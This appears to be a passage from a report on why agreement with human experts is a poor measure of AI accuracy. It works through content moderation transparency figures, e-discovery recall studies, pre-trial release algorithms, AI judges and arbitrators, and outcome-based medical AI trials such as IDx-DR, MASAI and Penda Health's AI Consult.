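The implied shares are rough because most companies rounded their figures, and YouTube gave ranges. Even so, they suggest that the companies measured very different things. YouTube's figures fit a broad mix of posts in which its system caught almost no violations. Its accuracy of 98.9% is nearly what a program would score by never flagging anything. TikTok's figures fit a set of cases in which nearly every post broke the rules. Removing every post would be about 96% accurate, compared with TikTok's 91.8%. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of cases, because its precision and sensitivity imply an accuracy of about 89% or more, which is higher than it reported. They may be averages over different countries or kinds of content.

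Ranking the platforms by accuracy would put Facebook above TikTok, even though Facebook reports missing almost half of violations and TikTok reports missing 6%. But ranking them by sensitivity would be no fairer, because it is much easier to find 94% of violations among posts that someone has already singled out than among all posts.

The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Companies count their own actions inconsistently. YouTube reported acting on its own initiative about 30 million times against users' content for breaking its terms, but the EU's public database of individual decisions contains only 170,000 of these actions.

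The DSA also requires independent audits. KPMG (2026) found that the share of positive audit opinions rose from 72% to 79% in the second year. But the auditors assessed compliance with the law, and a company can comply by publishing an accuracy figure that reveals little about its AI.

### Successful appeals

Appeals decided by an outside body provide a check that the company's own auditors don't control. Under the DSA, users can take disputes to independent settlement bodies. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases in one period and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

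That doesn't mean that 52% of moderation decisions are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Suppose that 20% of the users behind the 995 wrong removals in the running example appeal, and 4% of those behind the 2,500 correct ones. That makes 199 justified appeals and 100 unjustified ones. If the reviewers always decide correctly, 67% of appeals succeed, although only 28% of removals were wrong. The company could also accurately report that it reversed just 6% of its removals, which is far below the true error rate.

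If the company then makes appealing so hard that only a quarter as many people in each group try, 67% of appeals still succeed, but the share of removals reversed falls to about 1.4%. The AI appears to have improved, although it makes the same mistakes as before.

The people who appeal are also unrepresentative. A shop that depends on its account for sales has more reason to appeal than a teenager who lost one comment, and someone who writes in a minority language may struggle to explain a misunderstanding to the reviewer. Reviewers who can see the original decision may defer to it, as doctors do. Appeals reveal few missed violations, because users can contest a decision to leave a post up only if they reported it.

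### The move to AI review in 2026

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside companies that supply human moderators, such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, it promised to deploy its new AI systems only after they "consistently perform better than our current methods". By June, language models had replaced half of human review requests, and Meta aimed to have AI handle 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. People would still oversee high-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

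TikTok is making a similar change. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported in November that dismissed workers are contesting the cuts. TikTok had already marked 91% of its decisions in the EU database for late 2025 as fully automated.

Meta has published some evidence for its decision. In early tests, its systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams did and reduced error rates by more than 60%, according to a summary on daily.dev. In November, Meta reported smaller average gains, saying the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting against violating content and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta was responding to employees who had told the *Guardian* that the systems often removed legitimate posts and handled nuance badly, particularly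 in languages other than English.

Meta's figures are more useful than an agreement rate because they cover both wrong decisions and missed violations, and compare the AI with the people it replaces. But they show only relative improvement. If human reviewers performed like the AI in the running example, finding 2,500 of 5,000 violations and wrongly removing 995 posts, a system that improved on them by Meta's percentages would find 2,750 violations and wrongly remove about 866 posts. It would still leave 45% of violations up, and 24% of its removals would be wrong.

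The averages could also be accurate even if the employees are right about other languages. Suppose 80% of human reviewers' mistakes occur in English and a few other major languages, where the AI makes 25% fewer mistakes. If the AI made 35% more mistakes than humans in the remaining languages, it would still make 13% fewer overall.

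## Legal AI: what agreement with lawyers and judges leaves out

In a lawsuit, as on a social network, the items that matter are often a small share of a very large total. In a process called discovery, US litigants must give each other "responsive" documents, meaning those that fall within a valid request. Large companies may have to sort through millions of emails and files to find them, and they increasingly leave the sorting to AI. Researchers have also tested AI on deciding which defendants to release before trial and on deciding cases.

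Agreement with a lawyer or judge is a poor measure of how well an AI does all this work. Lawyers often disagree about which documents are responsive, nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, and a verdict can be right even if the reasoning or procedure behind it was wrong.

### How far lawyers agree about relevance

When Verizon bought the telephone company MCI, the US Department of Justice demanded documents about the deal. A team of 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million items, working seven days a week for about four months, at a cost of $13.6 million. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, used that review to test whether computers could do the work. Two new teams of experienced reviewers judged a random 5,000 of the documents, and two companies' systems sorted the whole collection. By the study's standard, a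 system would be a reasonable substitute for human review if it agreed with the original lawyers as often as a new human team did.

| Compared with the original lawyers | Agreement | Share of the lawyers' responsive documents found | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team A | 76% | 49% | 16% |
| Human team B | 72% | 54% | 16% |
| System C | 83% | 46% | 21% |
| System D | 84% | 53% | 23% |
| Selecting nothing | about 90% | 0% | 0% |

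Both systems passed. But the original lawyers had selected fewer than 10% of the documents, so a program that selected none of them would have agreed with the lawyers more often than either system or either human team.

Overlap, in the last column, is the number of documents both sides selected divided by the number that at least one side selected. It ignores documents that both passed over, so it isn't inflated when few documents are relevant. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) calculated an overlap of only 28% between teams A and B, who worked for the same company. They also cite a 2000 study by Ellen Voorhees in which pairs of professional information specialists judging the same documents had overlaps of 42–49%, among the highest reported.

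With so little overlap, an AI's score depends heavily on which lawyer supplies the reference decisions. Team A found 49% of the responsive documents when measured against the original review. Grossman and Cormack also measured the same decisions against a version in which a senior Verizon lawyer had settled the disagreements between teams A and B, and the figure rose to 77%. The 77% is probably too high, because the senior lawyer saw only the disputed documents, so any responsive documents that both teams had missed counted as correct rejections.

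### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Low agreement would matter less if it only reflected reasonable differences between the lawyers over what was relevant. Grossman and Cormack examined this possibility using emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, which a US government institute had used in a research competition. Lawyers wrote mock requests for documents, and a senior lawyer made the final decision whenever a competing team disputed a reviewer's judgement.

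On average, law students and professional reviewers would have found 59% of the responsive documents, and 32% of their selections would have been correct. Two teams that used computers to choose which documents to read found 77%, and 85% of their selections were correct. The difference between 59% and 77% was not statistically significant. Grossman and Cormack chose these two teams from eleven because they expected them to do well, and Cormack belonged to one of the two.

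Grossman and Cormack then read 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers had rejected, and judged that 65% of the rejections were plain mistakes. For example, one request covered the destruction of documents, and a reviewer rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. Another 31% came from misreadings of the senior lawyer's guidelines, and only 4% were debatable. Grossman and Cormack classified the rejections themselves, but their examples are persuasive. Much of the disagreement was ordinary error, and an AI that matched the reviewers would repeat it.

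### Recall and the discarded documents

Lawyers now usually judge a document review by its recall, the share of responsive documents it finds, because an incomplete search can harm their client. A court may tell the jury to assume that the missing documents would have hurt the party that failed to produce them. Lawyers' confidence is a poor guide to recall. Roitblat and colleagues recount a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron of a lawsuit over a train that failed to stop. The legal teams thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%.

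To estimate recall, someone has to check documents the AI rejected. Elusion is the share of rejected documents that are responsive, and it can be very low even when recall is poor. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, give an example with 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them responsive. The AI selects 8,500. Reviewers check 1,500 of the 491,500 rejected documents and find ten responsive ones, or 0.67%. That implies the AI missed about 3,300 responsive documents, so recall is only 67%. The AI would still be right about 99% of the collection, as in the running example of prescription renewals.

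Ten documents are also too few to estimate recall precisely. Ahmadia and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for recall at 41–83%, and that assumes the total of 10,000 is known, although it is also estimated from a sample. If 2% of the collection is responsive, reviewers have to read about 19,000 documents to estimate recall to within five percentage points.

Reviewers who know that the AI rejected every document in front of them may agree too readily, a bias listed in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's decisions at first. The reviewers can then recheck the documents on which they and the AI disagreed, but someone should log every decision they change, because this recheck can only raise the AI's score.

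Recall also counts every document equally, although one email admitting fraud can matter more to a case than a thousand calendar invitations. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2023 court order, in a case against the pharmacy chain Walgreens, that called for an estimate of both the number and importance of the missed documents.

### Language models in document review

To use a language model for document review, a lawyer writes a prompt that describes which documents are responsive. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, which sells such a tool, recommend refining the prompt on a small set of documents and then measuring recall on a fresh random sample before the model sorts the whole collection. The person who writes the prompt should not see the test documents.

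Even a careful test of recall measures agreement with someone's judgment. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave compared Relativity's tool, aiR, with a more conventional review of 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. In the conventional review, an older machine-learning system chose documents for junior lawyers to judge. An expert separately read a random sample of 1,000 documents and considered 73 responsive. Measured against the expert's judgments, aiR's recall was 88% and the conventional review's was 64%.

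Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, argue that this was not a fair comparison. In the conventional review, a document counted as found only if the junior lawyers also considered it responsive, and they rejected 34% of those the expert wanted. aiR's selections faced no such filter. Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall with the same rule for both tools:

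| | Junior lawyers make the final decision | The tool's selection stands |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 60% | 88% |
| Older system | 64% | 97% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the older system had selected 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. But the table shows that much of aiR's apparent advantage came from the junior lawyers' disagreements with the expert. The agreement rate would have been no better a guide. Redgrave's figures imply that the expert agreed with the conventional review on about 90% of the 1,000 documents and with aiR on 83%, but would have agreed with a tool that selected nothing on 93%.

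A program can also agree with an expert more closely than the lawyers it was trained on do. Cormack and Grossman used a method they had developed to train a program on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions. Its decisions overlapped with the expert's by 36%, compared with 32% for the lawyers, presumably because it didn't reproduce all their inconsistencies. Experts are inconsistent too. When an archivist in another study judged the same documents twice, the two sets of decisions overlapped by 60–81%.

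Recall can also look too high if the test leaves out part of the process. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case, LinkedIn used 25 keyword searches to choose which documents aiR would review. Suppose keyword searches find 70% of the responsive documents and an AI finds 90% of those. A test of the AI alone would show 90% recall, but the whole process would find only 63% of the responsive documents. When a review combines several methods, Ahmadia and colleagues therefore recommend testing it with a single sample from the full collection.

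The plaintiffs in that case asked for aiR's error rate and elusion estimates, but in July 2026 the court refused to order LinkedIn to provide them. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, explain that the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's work. Requiring one prevents endless disputes about process, but without seeing the rejected documents or any estimate of what they contain, the other side will struggle to show that something is missing. In 2025, however, a court in the same district let Uber check samples of the plaintiffs' lawyers' decisions about which social media posts were responsive, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

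### Pre-trial release and missing outcomes

After an arrest, a US judge often has to decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge bases this decision largely on a prediction of whether the person will return to court and commit no crimes before trial. Later events can show whether that prediction was right, so researchers don't have to treat the judge's decision as the correct answer.

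*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared an algorithm with judges in New York City by outcomes, mainly whether defendants failed to appear in court. In a simulation, the algorithm could either reduce these failures by up to 25% without jailing more people or jail 42% fewer people without increasing failures.

They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, which helped them see that judges were responding to "noise" as if it were useful information. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, found that an algorithm given only a defendant's mug shot could account for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions to jail people. An AI with access to the photographs could therefore agree with judges more often by learning to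 judge people by their faces.

Using outcomes has its own difficulty, because the judge's decision determines whether there is an outcome to observe.

| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would jail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | Behaviour known | Behaviour known |
| Judge jailed | Behaviour unknown | Behaviour unknown |

If the algorithm would have jailed someone whom the judge released, court records show whether that person returned to court, so a researcher can check who was right. If the algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, nobody can check, because the defendant had no opportunity to miss court. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. It means that outcomes are missing for exactly those disagreements that might allow a city to jail fewer people.

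Data on released defendants can't reliably show how jailed defendants with similar records would have behaved, because judges see things that the records leave out. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge jails 40 who seem likely to flee, perhaps because no relative has come to court to support them. Of the 60 released, six fail to return, so a researcher would conclude that people with this record have a 10% risk of failing to return. But if 16 of the 40 jailed defendants would also have failed to return, the true risk is 22%, and an algorithm that released all 100 would see more than twice as many failures as the researcher expected.

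### What lenient and strict judges reveal

Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants.

Suppose a lenient and a strict judge each handle 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 fail to return to court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 104 fail to return. The algorithm picks the 100 people it considers riskiest among the lenient judge's 900. Because these people were released, we know that 50 of them failed to return. Jailing all 100 would have left 800 people free, as many as under the strict judge, but only 85 would have failed to return, compared with the strict judge's 104.

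This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, but it tests only what happens when the algorithm jails more people than the lenient judge did. The result also depends partly on that judge's own 100 decisions to jail someone, so it doesn't test the algorithm alone. To simulate a large cut in the number of people in jail, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, using released defendants with similar records. The 42% figure is therefore less certain than a result based only on people whom judges released.

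*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual statistical corrections can fail even if the records contain everything the judges knew. For instance, if every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes for any of them. The paper proposes using the judges' consistent decisions to fill such gaps. This is sensible if judges are unanimous because the danger is obvious. But it makes agreement with judges the standard again, so the algorithm would learn any prejudice they all share.

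Missing outcomes can also hide discrimination. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) show that an algorithm whose input data differ systematically between groups can discriminate between people who would behave in the same way. They used the near-random assignment of New York judges to correct for the missing outcomes, and the resulting algorithms were free of this kind of discrimination and more accurate.

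Another objection is that judges may care about more than one outcome. A judge may worry more about a violent crime than a missed court date, or may want to avoid racial disparities in who goes to jail. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this and say that researchers must specify what a decision is meant to achieve. If an algorithm is designed for a different goal than the judge's, the two can disagree without either making a bad prediction.

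### Language models as judges

In most legal disputes, no later event shows who was right. If a court rules that a contract is void, nothing afterwards can confirm or refute the ruling. Comparing an AI's decisions with judges' decisions is therefore an obvious test, but the results can be hard to interpret.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. In an appeal in an invented war crimes case, the experiment varies whether the defendant is portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision is consistent with precedent. According to legal textbooks, precedent should affect the result and sympathy should not. GPT-4o followed precedent and was not influenced by sympathy, whereas the judges were. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by changing its prompts, without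 success.

An agreement rate would count these differences against GPT-4o, although it had followed the law more strictly. A *Washington Post* article quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests the result shows either how fallible or how wise judges are. Judges may have let an irrelevant detail distract them, or they may have sensed that strict application of a rule would be unjust. The experiment can't show which, because it has no independent measure of justice. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran conclude that AI should support human judges instead of trying to replicate them. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may decide differently.

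A verdict also reveals little about the reasoning behind it. Suppose an AI reasons correctly in 60% of appeals and, in the rest, is equally likely to reach either verdict. It would still agree with a perfect judge 80% of the time.

### Reasons and procedure

Courts usually have to give reasons for their decisions. Suppose a judge dismisses a claim for an unpaid debt because the lender waited too long to sue, and an AI dismisses it because it concludes the debt never existed. The decisions match, but the lender needs to know the reason to decide whether to appeal. If other courts followed the AI's reasoning, they might also reject valid claims that lenders had brought in time.

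A fair procedure can matter even when it wouldn't change the verdict. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who tried the case was paid for it only if he convicted the defendant. The Court held that the defendant had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him, so the trial was unfair even though an honest judge might well have convicted him too.

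Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, examine the use of language models to help write judicial opinions while a human judge keeps control and responsibility. They discuss technical, epistemic and procedural objections, and doubts about legitimacy. Agreement with judges could answer some of the technical objections, but it is weak evidence that the parties received a fair hearing or that the judge weighed the arguments.

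### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a private arbitrator's decision, called an award, instead of going to court. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a major US provider, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association trained the model on more than 1,500 real construction awards and then refined it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*.

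In cases handled by the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, the parties first check the AI's summaries of their claims. They also review its analysis of the case, and a human arbitrator issues the award. The Association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises cost savings of 35–45% and 20–25% faster resolution, but neither figure measures the quality of the awards.

The parties' checks can correct a misunderstanding before anyone decides the case. They also let the parties take part in the process, which an agreement rate cannot do. But they provide less evidence that the legal analysis is right. A model trained on past awards may learn arbitrators' habits, including their mistakes. The arbitrator who reviews the AI's analysis may also defer to it, as doctors sometimes defer to AI.

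An undetected mistake would be hard to correct, because US courts can overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or bias, and usually not for an ordinary legal error. The association limits the risk by requiring both parties to opt in and excluding cases with live witnesses. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says the system is not yet suitable for complex or subjective cases.

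### Can a consensus of lawyers be wrong?

Some people would say that expert consensus is the only truth in law. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, defined the law in 1897 as prophecies of what the courts will do. If Holmes was right, an AI's agreement with the courts directly measures whether it is correct about the law. This view is most plausible for questions such as whether a borderline email is responsive. Roitblat and colleagues declined to say which of Verizon's documents were truly relevant. Every legal system also has to give someone the final decision, or disputes would never end.

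The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a final decision can still be wrong. In a game, the scorer's ruling stands, but the scorer is supposed to apply a scoring rule and may apply it badly. Hart also pointed out that judges consult a rule to find a reason to decide one way or the other, not to predict their own decisions.

Legal practice fits Hart's view better. Before 1994, all 11 federal appeals courts that had considered the question allowed investors to sue people who had aided and abetted certain kinds of securities fraud. The Supreme Court then ruled, in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver*, that the securities statute did not allow such lawsuits. By the Supreme Court's reading, an AI that had always agreed with the appeals courts would have been wrong on this point every time.

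The Supreme Court justified its ruling by the text of the statute, which the appeals judges could also have read, and four of the nine justices argued that the majority had got it wrong. Both sides appealed to a standard other than the number of judges who agreed with them. That is a problem for the reply a follower of Holmes could make, that the Supreme Court's opinion is the one that counts.

The same is true of the Enron email about shredding. The request covered the destruction of documents, and the email was about destroying documents, so the wording of the request is enough to show that the reviewer who rejected it made a mistake, not a defensible judgment about relevance. The wording is less decisive in borderline cases, such as the 4% of missed documents that Grossman and Cormack considered debatable. In those cases, agreement with lawyers may be the best measure available, but even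 an excellent AI will often disagree with any one lawyer, because other lawyers would too.

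## Testing against outcomes and independent standards

In medicine, researchers can often test an AI against something other than a doctor's decision, such as better images, a biopsy or the patient's later health. These tests cost more than measuring how often the AI agrees with doctors, and they can also mislead. But unlike an agreement rate, they can show that an AI is right where doctors are wrong.

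### An eye test judged by better images

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness if doctors don't treat it in time. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for the disease in photographs of the eye and gives a result without a doctor's review. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision.

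The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care offices. Office staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the AI after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took a second, three-dimensional set that covered more than twice as much of the retina. Three readers at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded the second set by majority vote without knowing the AI's results. IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

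The table covers the 819 people who had results from both the AI and the reading centre. "Disease" means retinopathy that is more than mild, or swelling near the centre of the retina.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI detects disease | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| AI detects none | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The AI's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity about 90%. It agreed with the reading centre on only 89% of people, so it would fall short of Utah's 98% threshold. The researchers instead set separate targets for sensitivity and specificity beforehand, with advice from the FDA. For the AI to succeed, the results had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and they did. Abràmoff and colleagues also compare the results with higher figures of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the confidence interval for sensitivity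 runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not establish that the true figure is above 85%.

Most of the 25 cases the AI missed were less serious. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed a threat to their vision, including all 16 with the most advanced form of the disease.

Ordinary eye examinations would have been a poor reference standard. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who looked directly into patients' eyes found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. If such a doctor had supplied the reference decisions and found a third of the 198 cases, or 66, at least 107 of the AI's 173 correct detections would have counted as errors.

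The quality of the images matters as much as the skill of the people reading them. An almost identical version of the AI had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study, where experts graded the same flat photographs as the AI. They could not see swelling that shows up only in three dimensions, or mark the AI down for missing it. The doctors in the Doctronic trial have the same problem when they judge a renewal from the AI's own file.

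A separate scan that measures the thickness of the retina found central swelling in 19 people. Even in the better photographs, the readers had seen the swelling in only six of these people. The AI flagged 16 of the 19, although it may have reacted to other damage in some of them.

The AI could not give a result for another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease, because their photographs were too poor. Sensitivity falls to 83% if those ten count as misses and rises to 88% if they count as caught, on the assumption that the clinic refers them to a specialist.

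The trial also tested for only one disease. Eleven people had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the AI flagged only five of them. An eye doctor might have noticed the others. Nobody followed the participants to learn whether the AI's results saved anyone's sight.

### IDx-DR after approval

IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the system's results and reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found a randomised trial and post-launch evidence for IDx-DR, but no post-launch evidence for most competing eye-screening systems.

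A Dutch study shows how much the result can depend on the reference standard, even when experts supply it. Three retina specialists graded images from people with type 2 diabetes by two sets of criteria. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% by a European standard and 68% by an international one. The AI's answers were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came from how the specialists defined disease that needs a referral. Even by the international standard, 97% of the people the AI cleared were free of such disease, because few people had it.

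In that study, the AI detected only about 62–64% of cases of vision-threatening disease. This may be less alarming than it looks. The European version sorts patients into four grades, as *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* explains, so some of the misses may have been severe cases that the AI graded as moderate.

### Silent trials

During the IDx-DR trial, clinic staff never saw the AI's results. Researchers call this a silent trial, or shadow mode. The AI assesses real patients as they arrive, but nobody acts on its decisions, so its errors can't harm patients and it can't influence the doctors it is compared with.

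Silent trials are good at showing when an AI fails on new patients. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a swollen kidney in an infant is obstructed. In development, the model had a 90% chance of ranking an obstructed case above an unobstructed one. When the researchers ran it silently on new patients, that chance fell to 50%, no better than a coin toss. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the figure rose to 85–91% in two further silent tests.

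Hospitals also use silent trials to choose an AI's settings before it goes live. In one British trial, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists worked without seeing the AI's findings, which the team reviewed afterwards.

A silent trial can't show how people will respond to an AI. Doctors may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and patients may answer an AI's questions less fully than a doctor's. A silent trial also leaves some outcomes unknown, such as how a patient would have done on a drug that the AI would have renewed but the doctor refused. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a way to select and check a model before a trial that measures patients' health.

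Withholding an AI's warnings can also lead to deaths if the warnings are right. In a study in Kenya, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the AI had raised several urgent alerts that the clinician could not see.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast cancer screening by tracking what happened to women afterwards. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

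In the trial, two radiologists read each mammogram when AI was not used. When it was used, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Every mammogram was read by at least one radiologist, so the trial did not test whether AI could screen alone.

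| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. They are a useful outcome because the screening missed many of them. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, or roughly 82 cancers compared with 93, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

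The rise in sensitivity was significant but is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, which with AI was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%, even if every extra cancer had been overdiagnosed, meaning it would never have harmed the woman.

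There is some evidence against that explanation. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, which are more often harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of real benefit. Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

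The radiologists in the trial were moderately to highly experienced, so the results may not apply to beginners. The researchers also did not record race or ethnicity, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

### Non-inferiority and its sample size

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand. It had to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, but did not have to show that AI reduced them. Gommers and colleagues reported a confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI therefore passed narrowly, and a small increase remains possible.

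Passing such a test is much stronger evidence than a finding of "no significant difference", which a trial can produce simply by being too small. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

patients per group = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the rate of harm, which the formula assumes is the same in both groups. The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of passing an AI that is worse by the full margin (a one-sided 5% level), and 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of passing an AI that is as safe as usual care (80% power). If 2% of patients are harmed and the margin is one percentage point, each group needs about 2,400 patients.

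| Harm rate | Margin | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 percentage point | 2,400 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 9,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 49,400 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients a trial needs, so researchers are tempted to choose a wide one. If 2% of patients are harmed now, a margin of one percentage point would allow that to rise to 3%, an increase of half. At 100,000 patients a year, 1,000 more people would be harmed. Statistics can't determine whether that is acceptable in return for cheaper or faster care.

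The required sample sizes also rise if patients share a doctor, because their outcomes are then not independent. Multiplying by 1.5, a typical correction, raises the first row of the table to about 3,600 patients per group. Legion Health's two reviewed stages in Utah cover 1,250 requests in all and have no comparison group.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult software uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the medical record as the officer fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red warning that the officer must acknowledge.

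*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without access to the software. Penda assigned access at random. Physicians who knew nothing about the study rated a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with AI. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

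The physicians agreed poorly about which visits contained errors, with kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. This would be a serious weakness in a test of agreement, but it matters less in a randomised comparison, because raters who don't know which officers had AI should misjudge both groups about equally. These misjudgements tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. However, officers with AI also wrote longer notes, and the physicians judged only the notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care.

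Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the visits. On the quality of the patient's history, its scores were within a point of a physician's in 87% of cases, while a second physician's scores were that close in 78%. Despite this closer agreement, GPT-4.1's ratings made AI Consult look much more effective than the physicians' ratings did, with an estimated 47% reduction in history-taking errors instead of 32%.

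Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. About a week after their visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had access to AI were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

A later randomised trial at Penda used patients' health as its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,347 patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). A panel of family physicians, who didn't know which officers had AI, decided which patients' treatment had failed, for example because they returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or had a missed diagnosis.

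After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher with AI, at 2.2% of patients compared with 2.0% without it. The adjustment matters because the balance between the two groups varied by clinic. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics.

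In absolute terms, the estimate ranged from 13 fewer to 1 more failure per 1,000 patients. That range would satisfy a non-inferiority margin of one percentage point, but the researchers had not set a margin, and choosing one after seeing the results would defeat its purpose. They warn against reading the trial as proof of equal safety.

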